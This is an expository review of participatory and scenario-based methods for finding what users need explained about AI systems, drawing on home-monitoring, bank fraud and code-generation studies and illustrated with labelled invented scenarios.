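# Participatory and scenario-based methods for finding out what users need explained in AI systems

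## Why designers decide what to explain before how to explain it

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Much of their output consists of explanation algorithms, which compute an explanation from a model, such as a list of the inputs that most raised or lowered a prediction. A team designing an AI product first has to decide what its users need to know about the system, a step called needs specification. Since about 2018, researchers in human-computer interaction have proposed several methods for this step, many of which draw on two older traditions, participatory design and scenario-based design.

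### One risk score and three people

Suppose a hospital uses a program that estimates, on the day of discharge, how likely each patient is to be readmitted within a month. For a 78-year-old woman, it gives 64 per cent. Her doctor thinks she looks well, and wants to know why the number is so high and whether a visiting nurse would bring it down. The patient wants to know whether the number will delay her going home and what she can do about it. The hospital manager has to decide whether to keep paying for the program, and wants to know how often it is wrong and whether it works as well on surgical wards as on medical ones.

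If all three received a list of the most influential inputs (three admissions in the past year, kidney disease and age), the doctor would learn what drove the score but not how a nurse's care would affect it. The patient would learn only about her age and illnesses, which she already knows. The list wouldn't help the manager, because it describes one patient and the program's error rate is measured over thousands.

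Each of them still has an unmet explanation need, which is something a particular user has to know about an AI system to do a particular task or make a particular judgement. The manager needs to know the error rate for each ward. The doctor is an end user, a person who uses an AI product for her own task and did not build it. The patient is an affected person, someone about whom the system makes or informs a decision, even if she never sees the screen. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sort people more finely, into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, and add that one person can belong to several classes. Even these classes may be too coarse. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, point out that doctors and patients both make decisions with a medical tool much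 like this one. The doctor chooses a treatment to recommend and must justify it, while the patient chooses whether to go ahead and may have to explain that choice to her family.

Each of the three also has a mental model, their own picture of how the system works, which may be incomplete or wrong. The patient might believe that the program has read her doctor's notes when it has only counted her hospital stays. An explanation can be local, covering one output (why this woman got 64 per cent), or global, covering how the model works in general (past admissions weigh more than age across all patients). The list of three inputs is an example of feature importance, which shows how much each input contributed, in this case to a single prediction. A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ to produce another output. For example, with one admission instead of three,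 her score would have been 41 per cent.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) showed with a credit example that these forms are not interchangeable. The researchers trained a small neural network on credit data and presented it as a system that scores applications for a higher card limit. Nine people with no training in machine learning then saw three explanations of one applicant's score of 31, one at a time: feature importance, a counterfactual and a response curve. A response curve (technically, individual conditional expectation) plots how the applicant's score would change if one input changed and the rest stayed the same. The researchers asked the same four questions about each explanation.

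| Question about the applicant | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Response curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three inputs had the biggest impact on the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the current value of a given input help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would raising that input raise or lower the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

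"Yes" means that the explanation contains the information needed to answer the question. No column has four yeses, and the participants rarely noticed this. They also drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. Four of the nine took an input's negative contribution as a sign of which way to change that input, and seven assumed that the inputs named in the counterfactual must have mattered most to the original score.

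### Content and presentation

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) divides the design of explanations into two parts. The first is finding *what* to explain, meaning the right content for the product, its users and the moment of use. The second is deciding *how* to explain it, meaning the format of the presentation, which usually takes several rounds of design and testing. In the hospital example, the error rate for each ward is content, while whether the manager gets it as a table, a chart or a sentence in a monthly report is presentation.

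Designers decide what to explain first because good presentation cannot make up for the wrong content. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, give the example of somebody who asks why Mr Jones opened the window and is told that he was hot. The answer is true, short and clear, but it doesn't help a person who was wondering why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would be just as good a reason to do that. On this view, why-questions always have the form "why this rather than that?", and the second half usually goes unspoken. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, report that a designer of a sales-inventory tool had the same problem with LIME, a widely used explanation algorithm. LIME could attribute a forecast of poor sales to an item's boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

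Xuan and colleagues measured this in an online experiment with 316 people. Participants who saw only the feature-importance chart, with a brief note on what it conveyed, answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly when the chart contained the answer. When it did not, they correctly chose "cannot tell from this explanation" 28.7 per cent of the time. So they could read the chart reasonably well, but mostly did not recognise when it lacked the answer. Redrawing it would not have supplied the missing information. A chat system that pointed out what the chart could not establish, and then produced a different explanation that could, helped most. People who had used it recognised 65.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions. The participants were judging invented applications with nothing at stake, so the exact figures may not apply to people whose own credit is being decided.

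Showing users every explanation to avoid choosing what to explain looks like a poor default. In the interviews, Xuan and colleagues also showed people all three explanations side by side, which together covered all four questions. People tended to settle on the one they found most intuitive and use it for everything, treating the others as confirmation or ignoring them. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is.

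In practice, designers go back and forth between what to explain and how to explain it. What a team can explain depends partly on what the available algorithms can compute, and a user may first realise what is missing when they see a rough prototype, which already involves choices about presentation. Putting "what" first means only that a team should have some answer to it before spending effort on "how".

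### Explanations built for the people who build models

This point needs stating because XAI, for the most part, did not start from users. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) observed that most work relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had spent decades studying how people explain things to each other. In a separate paper, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg borrowed the software designer Alan Cooper's phrase for programmers who design for themselves, "the inmates running the asylum". As a check, they went through a 23-item reading list that the organisers of a 2017 XAI workshop had gathered from the community. Of the 17 research articles they judged to be on topic, 11 cited no social-science research on explanation, and one derived its method from such research. They called this a light scan and cautioned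 that a low score did not make a paper bad.

Eight years later, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) did a much larger count in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 XAI papers they collected, they found 128, or 0.7 per cent, that had tested an explanation on people. That share is probably too low, because the search caught a human study only if the paper's title or abstract mentioned it in certain words. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five tested with users. Even at that rate, most explanation methods are not tested on the people they are supposed to help.

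The picture was similar inside companies. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Where organisations used local explanations, they were mainly for machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models. Few reached end users because, interviewees said, explanations often clashed with the judgement of domain experts, some took too long to compute on the spot, and some risked leaking private data. The same pattern appears in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommenders. Some participants described explanations as debugging aids, and two organisations said they would not show them to readers. Liao, Gruen and Miller found that published guides for choosing an explanation algorithm also address data scientists,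 and sort the options by stages of model development.

A debugging tool's output is useful to engineers, but it causes trouble when a team gives it to someone with a different purpose. *Principles for Making Transparent Algorithmic Systems*, an online guide from Data Responsibly, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns from SHAP, a popular explanation algorithm, that age counted most against the application. An engineer could investigate that result, but according to the guide, the applicant can do nothing with it. That perhaps overlooks applicants who suspect discrimination, who could do a good deal with it. The designer still has to know which of these people will read the explanation.

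### Two traditions from outside AI

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study from a clinical setting, reports that there was still no standard way to find out what end users need explained. People who tried to develop one had earlier work to build on.

In participatory design, the people who will use or live with a system share in the decisions about it. The approach took shape in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when computers were arriving in factories and workers had little say in how. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union so that its members could judge new systems for themselves and bargain over them. In the 1980s, the UTOPIA project brought Nordic graphic workers and researchers together to design tools for newspaper production, partly by acting out the work with mock-ups. The tradition rests on the political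 claim that people should have a say in what changes their work. It also rests on a practical claim, which Suresh and colleagues restate for AI, that everyone with a stake in a system has useful expertise from experience, much of it hard to put into words. Eiband and colleagues applied the approach to AI in 2018 with a five-stage process, which they tried on a commercial fitness app.

Scenario-based design has a different origin. In the 1950s Herman Kahn and other strategists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote scenarios to think through how a nuclear war might begin. Software designers later adopted the form, above all John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson in the 1990s. Their scenarios are short stories about a person using a system in a particular setting, and designers write them early, often before the system exists, to identify requirements. If a story about the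 discharge program has a nurse alone on the ward at ten at night when a patient's score suddenly jumps, it becomes obvious that somebody must be able to find out what changed. Wolf's explainability scenarios apply the technique to what people might need to understand about an AI system. Such stories take little effort to write, but because the designer invents them, they can easily repeat the designer's assumptions about who the users are and what puzzles them.

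### Asking about what one does not know exists

Designers can ask users for their questions instead of inventing them, but users may know too little to ask. Miyake and Norman (1979) described this difficulty in the title of their paper, *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*. They gave easier and harder learning material to novices and to learners with some training. The novices asked more questions than the trained learners on the easier material but fewer on the harder material. Designers therefore can't treat a beginner's lack of questions about a complicated system as evidence that the beginner understands it.

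AI products make this worse because much of what they do is hidden. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), a study of self-driving cars, participants who did not know that several subsystems share the driving asked about the car as if it were one system. Some users cannot even tell whether a product is doing any intelligent processing, which is one of the user questions that *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) found implied in the research literature. Someone who thinks a news feed just lists the latest stories will not ask why an item is at the top.

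Professionals also have trouble saying what they need explained. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) reports this difficulty among participants in interviews, brainstorming and task analysis at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck. They did not agree on what an explanation was, and in brainstorming they kept returning to system properties they already knew how to discuss.

Rewording the question does not solve the problem. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes how open questions and lists of options both bias the answers. An open question makes people guess at what they might have wanted, which produces a hypothetical bias. A list of possible explanations makes them say yes to nearly everything, since there seems to be no reason to refuse; the literature calls this the "why-not mentality". Deters and colleagues instead asked 66 people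 to recall moments of confusion with software they had just been using, and what they did at the time. From the answers they compiled 17 kinds of behaviour that a program could detect, such as repeated input errors. Asking about real events avoids some of the guessing, but it still misses needs that users never felt as confusion, such as that of the patient with a false belief about her doctor's notes.

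Designers can also give people something concrete to react to. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), 13 participants read twelve step-by-step descriptions of software in use and marked where they would want an explanation. The researchers identified 153 needs from these annotations, without a working product. It is unclear how many of those needs people would still have when using the real software.

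What a method shows people also affects what they ask for. When Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about their products, they collected 170 questions that users ask about AI. Only three were "what if this input were different?" questions. But when the researchers showed the designers cards with typical questions, an early version of their XAI Question Bank, the designers readily thought of uses for answers to what-if questions, such as letting a supply-chain manager try out changes and see the effect on cost. Few commercial products offered that kind of explanation at the time, so users had seldom seen one.

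## Wolf's explainability scenarios for monitoring older people at home

In Carroll and Rosson's scenario-based design, a scenario has a setting, one or more actors, their goals, and a sequence of actions and events. The goals make it more than a list of operating steps. "The user opens the alert" is only a step, but if the user is a man on a railway platform who opens it because his mother isn't answering the phone, a designer can start to work out what information he needs from the alert.

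Carroll and Rosson begin with problem scenarios, which describe how people manage now, based on observation and interviews. The designers then write design scenarios, in which the same people pursue the same goals with the proposed system. The first round covers what people will do, the second adds what information the system will give them, and the third adds how they will operate it. Designers can find many explanation needs in the first round, before anyone has drawn a screen.

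Carroll's *Requirements development in scenario-based design* describes a project in which teachers and software developers set out to build a virtual physics laboratory. They observed classrooms to find needs and opportunities, then wrote scenarios of future lessons to try out possible designs on paper.

The group examined its scenarios with claims analysis, in which designers list a feature's likely good and bad effects on the people in the story. Suppose pupils in two schools share a simulated pendulum. The good effects are that a school with no equipment can run the experiment and that the pupils have to explain their reasoning to strangers. The bad effects are that nobody handles a real pendulum and that one confident pupil may do all the clicking. Each entry is a guess that the team can test later. Writing down the bad effects also makes it harder to approve a feature just because its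 story ends well.

### Ageing in place

Wolf (2019) brought this method to AI in *Explainability scenarios*. She addresses a problem for designers, who cannot easily tell what people will need to understand once a system is running in a complicated setting such as a home. Her worked example is monitoring for "ageing in place", or growing old at home instead of moving into care. These systems typically use motion, door or bed sensors to learn a person's routine, and alert somebody when it changes.

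Wolf returned to ageing in place with Kathryn Ringland in *Designing Accessible, Explainable AI (XAI) Experiences* (2020), which describes four groups who deal with the same monitoring system: the older person, their adult children, healthcare providers and care facility administrators. They differ in technical skill, how much attention they can spare and what they want to know. An administrator may have the system open all day, for example, while a daughter may glance at it between meetings.

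The explanations that residents and relatives need also change over time. A daughter who has used the system for a year knows how it usually behaves and may want fuller explanations than she did at the start. Over the same year, her father's memory may have got worse, so that he needs simpler ones. A designer therefore can't rely on one fixed explanation for relatives and another for residents.

A simpler explanation still has to cover what matters to the person. A man whose memory is failing has as much reason as before to know who is watching him, and perhaps more, since he may forget that he agreed to be watched.

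Wolf and Ringland also point out that many explanations are visual. A system may, for example, highlight the part of a photograph that led to its classification, which does not help someone who cannot see the highlight. A product aimed at older people, many of whom have poor sight, therefore cannot rely on charts alone.

Their other case, an AI system that supports people with depression, raises a different need. A model trained on someone's past moods relies on the past predicting the future, but depression doesn't progress in a straight line, and a bad day today need not mean a worse one tomorrow. The user may need to know that the assumption behind the model fits the illness poorly. Even an accurate list of the inputs to one prediction would not reveal this. It is also harder to decide when to explain, because therapists sometimes delay sharing information for the patient's benefit.

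### Three needs from one short scenario

The following scenario is an invented illustration and does not come from Wolf's paper.

> Teresa Lund is 81 and lives alone. A program learns her routine from motion sensors in her hall, kitchen and bathroom, and alerts her son Erik and a district nurse when the routine changes. At 7.40 on a Tuesday morning, as Erik is about to board a train, his phone shows "Unusual night. Fall risk: medium." He rings his mother, who is in the shower and doesn't answer, so he asks a neighbour to go in with the spare key. Teresa is fine, but rather cross. She knew the sensors would call for help if she fell, but not that they reported on her nights. In the afternoon the nurse opens the same alert, sees "bathroom activity high" and suspects a urinary infection. In fact, Teresa's granddaughter had stayed over and got up four times.

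A designer can find explanation needs in the story by looking at each point where someone has to decide or judge something, noting what that person knows, and identifying the missing fact that would make a difference. The designer then records that fact as a need, without yet saying how to display it.

Erik had to decide whether to send someone into the flat. He knew that the fall risk was "medium" and that his mother wasn't answering, but not whether the program had detected a fall or only estimated the chance of one, or whether she had moved since. If he had known that the kitchen sensor had registered movement at 7.30, he might well have waited ten minutes and rung again. So a relative who gets an alert needs to know whether it reports an event or a forecast, and when the sensors last registered movement.

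Teresa was making a slower judgement about whether to keep the sensors at all. She needed to know what the system generally reports about her and to whom, which no explanation of Tuesday's alert would have included. She needed this information before she agreed to the installation, and she will need it again if the family adds another recipient.

The nurse had to decide whether to arrange a urine test. She already had the most influential input, the bathroom activity, but it misled her. She needed to know that the sensors register movement without identifying who is moving, so the system cannot tell Teresa from a visitor. This is also a general fact, but it is most useful when she reads a particular alert.

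Claims analysis can then test a proposed way of meeting these needs. Suppose the team adds the observation behind the alert, "six bathroom visits, usually two". Erik can see that the program did not detect a fall, and the nurse has a figure to ask Teresa about. But Erik then learns how often his mother goes to the bathroom, which she may not want him to know. The exact count may also make it easier to forget that somebody else could have made some of the visits. The team therefore has to decide how much detail Erik and Teresa each receive.

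### Do needs emerge in use?

Wolf describes explanation requirements as emergent, meaning that they arise as people use a system in a particular place. If people discover what they need only by using a system, it is hard to see how a designer could find those needs beforehand by writing scenarios, as Wolf proposes.

On a modest reading, the claim is that needs depend on circumstances, and that a designer who imagines enough circumstances will find many of those needs. Wolf and Ringland go further and argue that designers cannot fully program explanation in advance, because people and systems have to work out the meaning between them as they interact. If they are right, a team can use a scenario to anticipate that Erik will have questions at 7.40 in the morning, but not to anticipate every question he will have.

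Wolf also studied the question in workplace systems. *Explainability in Context* (Wolf and Blomberg, 2019) drew lessons from an intelligent system in IT services. *Who needs to know what, when?* (Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) reported a broader interview study. The researchers interviewed 30 employees of a large technology and consulting company, called TechCorp in the paper, in August and September 2019. Most were researchers or data scientists, and the rest included product managers, technical strategists and designers. All had worked on AI projects that process text, such as legal contracts or medical documents, and had explained such an application to somebody else.

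According to these employees, both the people asking and their questions changed as a project went on.

| Stage of the project | Who asked | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Researchers and developers | Why it makes its predictions, what language patterns it has learned, whether it has picked up a bias |
| Trying it out with a client | Clients and their subject experts | What data it learned from, whether it will suit their own data, roughly how it works, whether it meets privacy rules |
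| Running it | Clients and business users | Why an output is not what they expected, and what they can do about it |

Some of the accounts fit the idea of emergence well. One service produced lists of leading medical experts, such as the top 100 people studying a type of cancer in the European Union. Clients asked for an explanation when a name they expected was missing, which could happen if the program had wrongly merged different people's records. Until they saw the list, they had no reason to ask about merged records. Another interviewee said that people look for explanations when something surprises them, and otherwise carry on without much notice.

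The users could also change. A product manager described a client whose data-science team at first included someone fairly familiar with maintaining AI models. In later work with the same client, responsibility passed to IT operations staff who had little experience with AI. What users needed explained changed because of a staffing decision, which a designer could hardly have predicted from the model.

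Sometimes the project teams learned what clients needed by first giving them the wrong kind of explanation. A researcher working with medical experts began with diagrams of the model and even equations. After a few weeks, her team switched to examples and a general description of the model.

Other accounts suggest that designers can foresee many of the questions users will ask. A researcher who had helped build a tool for writing job descriptions expected users to ask how it had generated the text, and prepared for the question. A data scientist's clients often asked whether they could change a factor the model identified in their business, and if not, how knowing about it would help. Her example was the number of dependents on a loan application. Designers could have anticipated that question before anyone built the model by writing a scenario that followed a loan officer through one afternoon.

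The drawback identified in the claims analysis of Teresa's alert also came up at TechCorp. A researcher on a project that used a workplace forum to predict employee engagement warned that explanations could reveal who had written each post, or at least which department the writer worked in.

These interviews support the modest reading better than the stronger one. They show that needs differ between stages and that some questions arise only after a surprising output. But because the company's projects were confidential, Dhanorkar and colleagues did not interview any clients or end users, and relied instead on staff members' memories of what other people asked. This evidence leaves out any need that a client never mentioned to TechCorp and anything a user sorted out alone. The projects also all involved text and came from one company. To show that needs form during use, researchers would have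 to follow the same users from before they encountered a system until well afterwards, and compare what they asked for at each point.

### Needs that the author puts into the story

In Teresa's story, the nurse's need to know that the sensors cannot tell people apart arises only because the granddaughter stays overnight. A writer who had never thought about overnight guests would have left her out, and the nurse's suspicion of an infection would have looked like a sign that the system was working correctly. A scenario's author may have written in the needs it appears to reveal, and may have left out others that matter more.

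Designers raised this worry long before XAI. McInerney and Muller (2003), in *Scenarios in Practice*, report on a workshop about using scenarios in industry, with Rosson among its eight participants. One participant spoke of "user requirement fantasies", stories from project sponsors and marketing staff that supposedly illustrate user needs but have no validity. The participants also said that existing users could be so used to the current way of working that they had trouble imagining another, and that system builders tended to jump to a solution. The workshop did not get to the biases of user-centred designers, which McInerney and Muller call ironic. Designers often write the scenarios, so their biases probably matter most.

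A scenario can also mislead because it reads like a real person's account. McInerney and Muller explain, from the point of view of participatory design, that readers may believe they are hearing from users and sympathising with them, when the story came from an intermediary. Teresa's irritation is easy to believe, but a team can't learn from it how common such irritation is among people who live with sensors.

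The scenarios in the workshop's exercises depended heavily on who wrote them. One task was to choose scenario topics for a city website where people could register for swimming classes. One participant thought of a stroke patient about to leave hospital who needed to swim for exercise, a group of parents booking the pool for a birthday party, and an aspiring Olympic athlete. Another listed normal registration, registration with a time conflict, and logging on. Both lists are reasonable, but a team using only the second would probably never have asked what a recovering patient needs to know about a session.

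The participants thought it impossible to remove bias altogether, and recommended involving several groups so that their biases would offset one another. For instance, a marketing sponsor might give up a favourite idea after a user rejected it. The participants also doubted that any set of scenarios could be complete or representative, and preferred a few well-justified scenarios to a large, unscreened collection. Their advice was to map out the domain before choosing topics, to include cases where something goes wrong, and to check that every type of person appears at least once.

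For home monitoring, a map of the domain would have to include everyone who enters the home, so it might well have included the granddaughter. Visitors are easy to miss. McInerney and Muller observe that scenarios usually describe the task in most detail, the user in less and the surroundings in least. This is a particular weakness for finding explanation needs, since what Erik and the nurse needed to know depended on a train about to leave and a guest in the spare room.

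Even a varied team can share a blind spot if nobody on it has lived with such a system, so the objection is serious for anyone who treats the results as findings about older people. Wolf makes the smaller claim that scenarios are a design resource, which helps a team envision requirements while the system is still easy to change. The three needs in Teresa's story are therefore things to ask older people, relatives and nurses about, and a team should be ready to drop any that these people do not recognise. Scenarios take little enough effort to make this approach reasonable, provided that somebody does consult them.

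More recent work has tied scenarios more closely to evidence. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), a study of how older adults perceive explanations from a conversational assistant named Robin, began with 50 short prompts and ended with eight household scenarios. The researchers chose the activities using research about everyday tasks in later life and field studies of older adults using voice assistants at home. Half the scenarios were routine reminders and half were emergency alerts, a division based on earlier interviews with older adults. This evidence makes the situations more likely to be realistic, but it does less to show what people need explained. In every scenario Robin had already acted and given an explanation, so participants were reacting to what the researchers had chosen to include.

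The contrast between routine and emergency seems worth building into the scenarios. Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, found that older adults' responses to explanations from AI at home depended heavily on the context. *Situativity, functionality and trust* used a similar contrast in medicine, interviewing healthcare stakeholders about a diagnosis scenario and a documentation scenario that differed in how much the AI influenced decisions and how much data it processed. Varying the situation in this way gives a team some idea of which needs apply to the product in general and which arise only in particular situations.

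Older people can also write the scenarios themselves. Van Leersum, in *How older adults imagine explainable AI and co-create personal AI scenarios*, argues that designers and researchers often leave older adults out of design, and that AI for ageing in place may reinforce ageism as a result. Older adults in that project helped to create scenarios about AI in their own lives and future care. The older person in Wolf and Ringland's case, who needs ever simpler explanations, is realistic, but is also the example a younger designer is most likely to think of first. People who write about their own futures may be wrong about what they will want in ten years, but they are less likely to define themselves by memory loss. Other researchers have written the scenarios themselves and then discussed them with the people concerned, including bank fraud experts and programmers.

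## Scenarios discussed with bank fraud experts and with programmers

In a bank's fraud team, people review payments that a computer model has marked as suspicious. They know a great deal about fraud and usually little about the model, so they can describe how they decide whether to block a payment but probably couldn't say which explanation algorithm they want. For *Scenario-based requirements elicitation for user-centric explainable AI*, Cirqueira, Nedbal and colleagues (2020) interviewed banking fraud experts, derived scenarios with them, and used the scenarios to turn the experts' knowledge into requirements. Wolf's method, by contrast, lets a designer write the story alone. IVI, an Irish research institute involved in the project, names the partner bank as Raiffeisenlandesbank Oberösterreich.

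### From a flagged payment to seven requirements

A made-up case gives an idea of the work that such a scenario describes.

> At ten past six on a Monday morning, the model estimates a 91 per cent chance that a transfer of 4,800 euros is fraud. Petra Hofer, who reviews flagged payments, has eleven more waiting. The request came from a phone the customer has never used, and he has never paid the recipient before. Petra looks first at what made the payment stand out, then at his earlier large transfers, and then at whether other customers have paid the same recipient. Two have, both in the past week. She blocks the transfer and rings the customer, who wants to know why the bank stopped it.

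As in Teresa's story, Petra's needs follow from what she is trying to do. She compares the transfer with earlier ones, so she needs to see similar cases. She looks for other customers who have paid the same recipient, so she needs to see connections between cases. For the phone call, she needs a reason she can give in plain words.

The real interviews and a literature review produced a list of 13 tasks that fraud experts carry out. One of the first is to look at which attributes of a payment matter most. *Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* (Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica, 2021) groups the tasks into seven requirements. For instance, comparing, clustering and contrasting cases all fall under "similarity and previous pattern matching".

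| Requirement | What the system should give the fraud expert |
|---|---|
| Confidence and limitations | How probable fraud is in each case, and how well the model performed on past data |
| Similarity and previous patterns | Earlier cases that resemble this one, and some that don't |
| Interactivity | Ways to change the view or the level of detail while comparing cases |
| Relationships | Links between attributes, within one case and across several |
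| Importance of attributes | Which attributes the model relies on to classify cases |
| Inference path | The model's reasoning, as rules in language that fraud experts use |
| Impact on specific decisions | How the attributes affected the classification of this payment |

Interactivity concerns presentation, but the other six requirements are explanation needs. Some of them closely resemble descriptions of existing explanation algorithms, which may have influenced their wording. For example, a global feature-importance chart shows the importance of attributes, and a local one shows their impact on a specific decision. In the same study, the researchers reviewed 177 papers on explanation methods, about two-thirds of which used global feature importance.

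Researchers can reduce this risk by asking people about their actions rather than about explanations. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), doctors imagined choosing a drug dose for a hospital patient whom other doctors were also treating, and teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. The researchers asked questions that required no technical knowledge of AI: which parts of the screen helped, what the participants would change, and what they could do with each piece of information.

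Scenarios derived from interviews might describe only how the interviewees' own bank works. To check this, Cirqueira, Nedbal and colleagues reviewed fraud detection research in XAI and in visual analytics (which builds interactive charts for analysts), and concluded that the scenarios could be used more widely. Repeating the interviews at another bank would have been a stronger test, because published papers can all overlook the same thing. According to the 2021 paper, for example, earlier XAI work on fraud gave experts explanations without first finding out what the experts needed.

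The researchers also took the requirements back to the bank, as part of a set of design principles that matched each requirement to suitable explanation methods. Experts there found the terms in the first version ambiguous. Three fraud experts, each with at least three years' experience, then discussed the revised principles in one-hour interviews. They found the principles clear, but wanted examples of cases and of what happens to a customer during a fraud. The researchers suggested adding scenarios like those from 2020, and the experts agreed. A list of requirements is easier to check than a scenario, but it leaves out the circumstances that make each requirement understandable.

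In a separate test without human participants, Cirqueira and colleagues ran a mock-up on real transactions from ten customers. They altered the attributes that an explanation named as important and counted how many alterations it took to switch the model's prediction. For both local and global feature importance, this took fewer alterations than changing attributes at random in six of eight cases. This suggests that the explanations usually described the model correctly, but the test did not measure whether fraud experts need them.

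The 2021 interviews did not include customers, although the researchers mention that fraud experts have to tell customers why a payment looked suspicious. The man in the made-up case needs to know how to get his transfer released, and none of the seven requirements covers that.

### Alex and the code generator

Programmers are closer to the technology than fraud reviewers, but most had never used a tool that writes code when GitHub's Copilot first appeared. For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) ran nine online workshops to find out what programmers would want to know about such a tool. The 43 participants all worked for one large IT company. The paper calls them software engineers, though only 17 had that job title. The others were mostly researchers, data scientists and software architects, and all but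 three had worked with AI.

Every scenario featured Alex, a software engineer whose team has just received an AI system and may ask for more information about it. In one, the system translates code from Java to Python. In another, it completes a function from a comment and the first lines. In the third, it writes code from a request in ordinary English. Each scenario was discussed in three workshops of about an hour, with three to six people in each.

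The code in the scenarios was real output from two systems, Copilot and a translation model called TransCoder. The translated program, which converts numbers to Roman numerals, contained a subtle bug that the facilitator pointed out to see how people would react. The other task was to count the prime numbers in an input. In one of the study's mock-ups, a comment describes this task, but the code below it reads a single number and reports whether it is prime, a mismatch that a programmer in a hurry could easily accept.

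The facilitator asked participants to imagine they were Alex and write down what Alex would want to know. They had seven minutes to post questions on a shared board. They then grouped similar questions, discussing their reasons, and each voted for up to three as the most important. The discussion let participants build on each other's ideas, which they could not do in a one-to-one interview.

Sun and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 categories. The table lists them from most to least frequent and compares them with the XAI Question Bank, which came mainly from decision-support products.

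| Category | Example | In the Question Bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | How specific must a request be to get good code? | No |
| Output | Will a translation keep the original variable names? | Yes |
| How it works in general | How does it generate code? | Yes |
| Performance | How correct will the translation be? | Yes |
| How to get a better result | How can I make it write more efficient code? | Yes |
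| Control | Can I choose which packages it uses? | No |
| Why, or why not | Why didn't my input work? | Yes |
| Data | Where does its training code come from? | Yes |
| System requirements and impact | Can I use it in a closed-source project? | No |
| Limitations | Which situations does it not cover? | No |
| What if | What happens if the input is invalid? | Yes |

Lim and Dey's older list of questions, compiled for devices that respond to their surroundings, already included input and control. So only two categories, system requirements and limitations, were absent from both lists.

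Input was the largest category, with about 16 per cent of the questions, because Alex has to write the input himself and can get different code by phrasing the same request differently. One group asked whether he should write small functions that are easy to name, or long comments for complicated ones. Another asked whether he could describe a whole problem in one sentence. Petra has no reason to ask how to phrase the payment her model scores, because its attributes are fixed before she sees it.

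Generated code also raises questions that a fraud score does not. A fraud probability is a single number, and a later investigation can establish whether the payment was fraudulent. Correct code can still be slow or impossible for a colleague to read, and participants mentioned correctness, running time, memory use, readability and ease of testing as separate aspects of quality. They also asked about conditions on using the code outside the tool, such as whether a company may include it in a commercial product.

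"Why" questions ranked only seventh, although much XAI research tries to answer them. People mostly asked why after a surprising or suspicious result. Before then, they wanted to know what input they could give the system and what output to expect. Sun and colleagues point out that research on explaining generative models had focused on the models' internal representations, which answers few of these questions.

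Some of the needs probably reflected the tools' weaknesses. TransCoder translated correctly only 30 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the languages, so its users had good reason to want advice on phrasing. One participant wondered how learning to structure requests for the system differed from learning another programming language. A system that copes with vague requests would help such a user more than an explanation of how to write precise ones.

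It was also difficult to find out from the workshops what beginners need. Less experienced participants generally asked fewer questions, as Miyake and Norman's novices did with hard material. Sun and colleagues suggest that beginners may need explanations before they ask, or a separate training session.

### What a lone author would probably have missed

Sun and colleagues proposed four features in the second half of each workshop, so we can roughly compare the designers' ideas with what participants added.

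The first feature was model documentation with only the headings filled in. Participants most often wanted examples of inputs with their outputs, and tutorials on getting good results. They asked for measures of the generated code, such as its efficiency or the time it saves, in addition to the model's test results. They also wanted to know which licences apply to the training data and the generated code.

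For the second feature, the designers drew a wavy line under code the model was unsure about. Participants liked it but found it insufficient. They asked what exactly the model was unsure of, since a line of code could be correct but slow. They wanted to see the alternatives it had considered and run just the doubtful part. Many also wanted the system to stop and ask them a question. One person suggested the simpler option of showing the exact request that a piece of code came from, so that Alex could check whether he had written what he meant.

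The third feature highlighted the earlier text that most influenced a selected piece of output. Participants thought they could use this to learn which part of a request to change. Several wanted to select a whole line or function instead of a fragment, because that is how they read code.

The last feature, which was barely designed, was a picture of Alex among his teammates. The researchers asked what he might want to know about his teammates' use of the AI and collected 111 responses. Participants wanted to learn which errors colleagues had run into, how they had tested the system, and whether a person or the AI had written a given piece of code. Someone who thinks of explanation as describing a model would probably not have asked about authorship, which matters in a team because someone has to answer for the code when it fails.

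The bank's fraud experts stressed that customers' behaviour changes over time, so what is typical for a customer this year may not have been last year. They also suggested that one team could use a short list of influential attributes to filter out simple cases and pass harder ones to colleagues, who would see fuller explanations. The two teams would then need different explanations even though they do the same job, which a scenario about a single reviewer would not have revealed.

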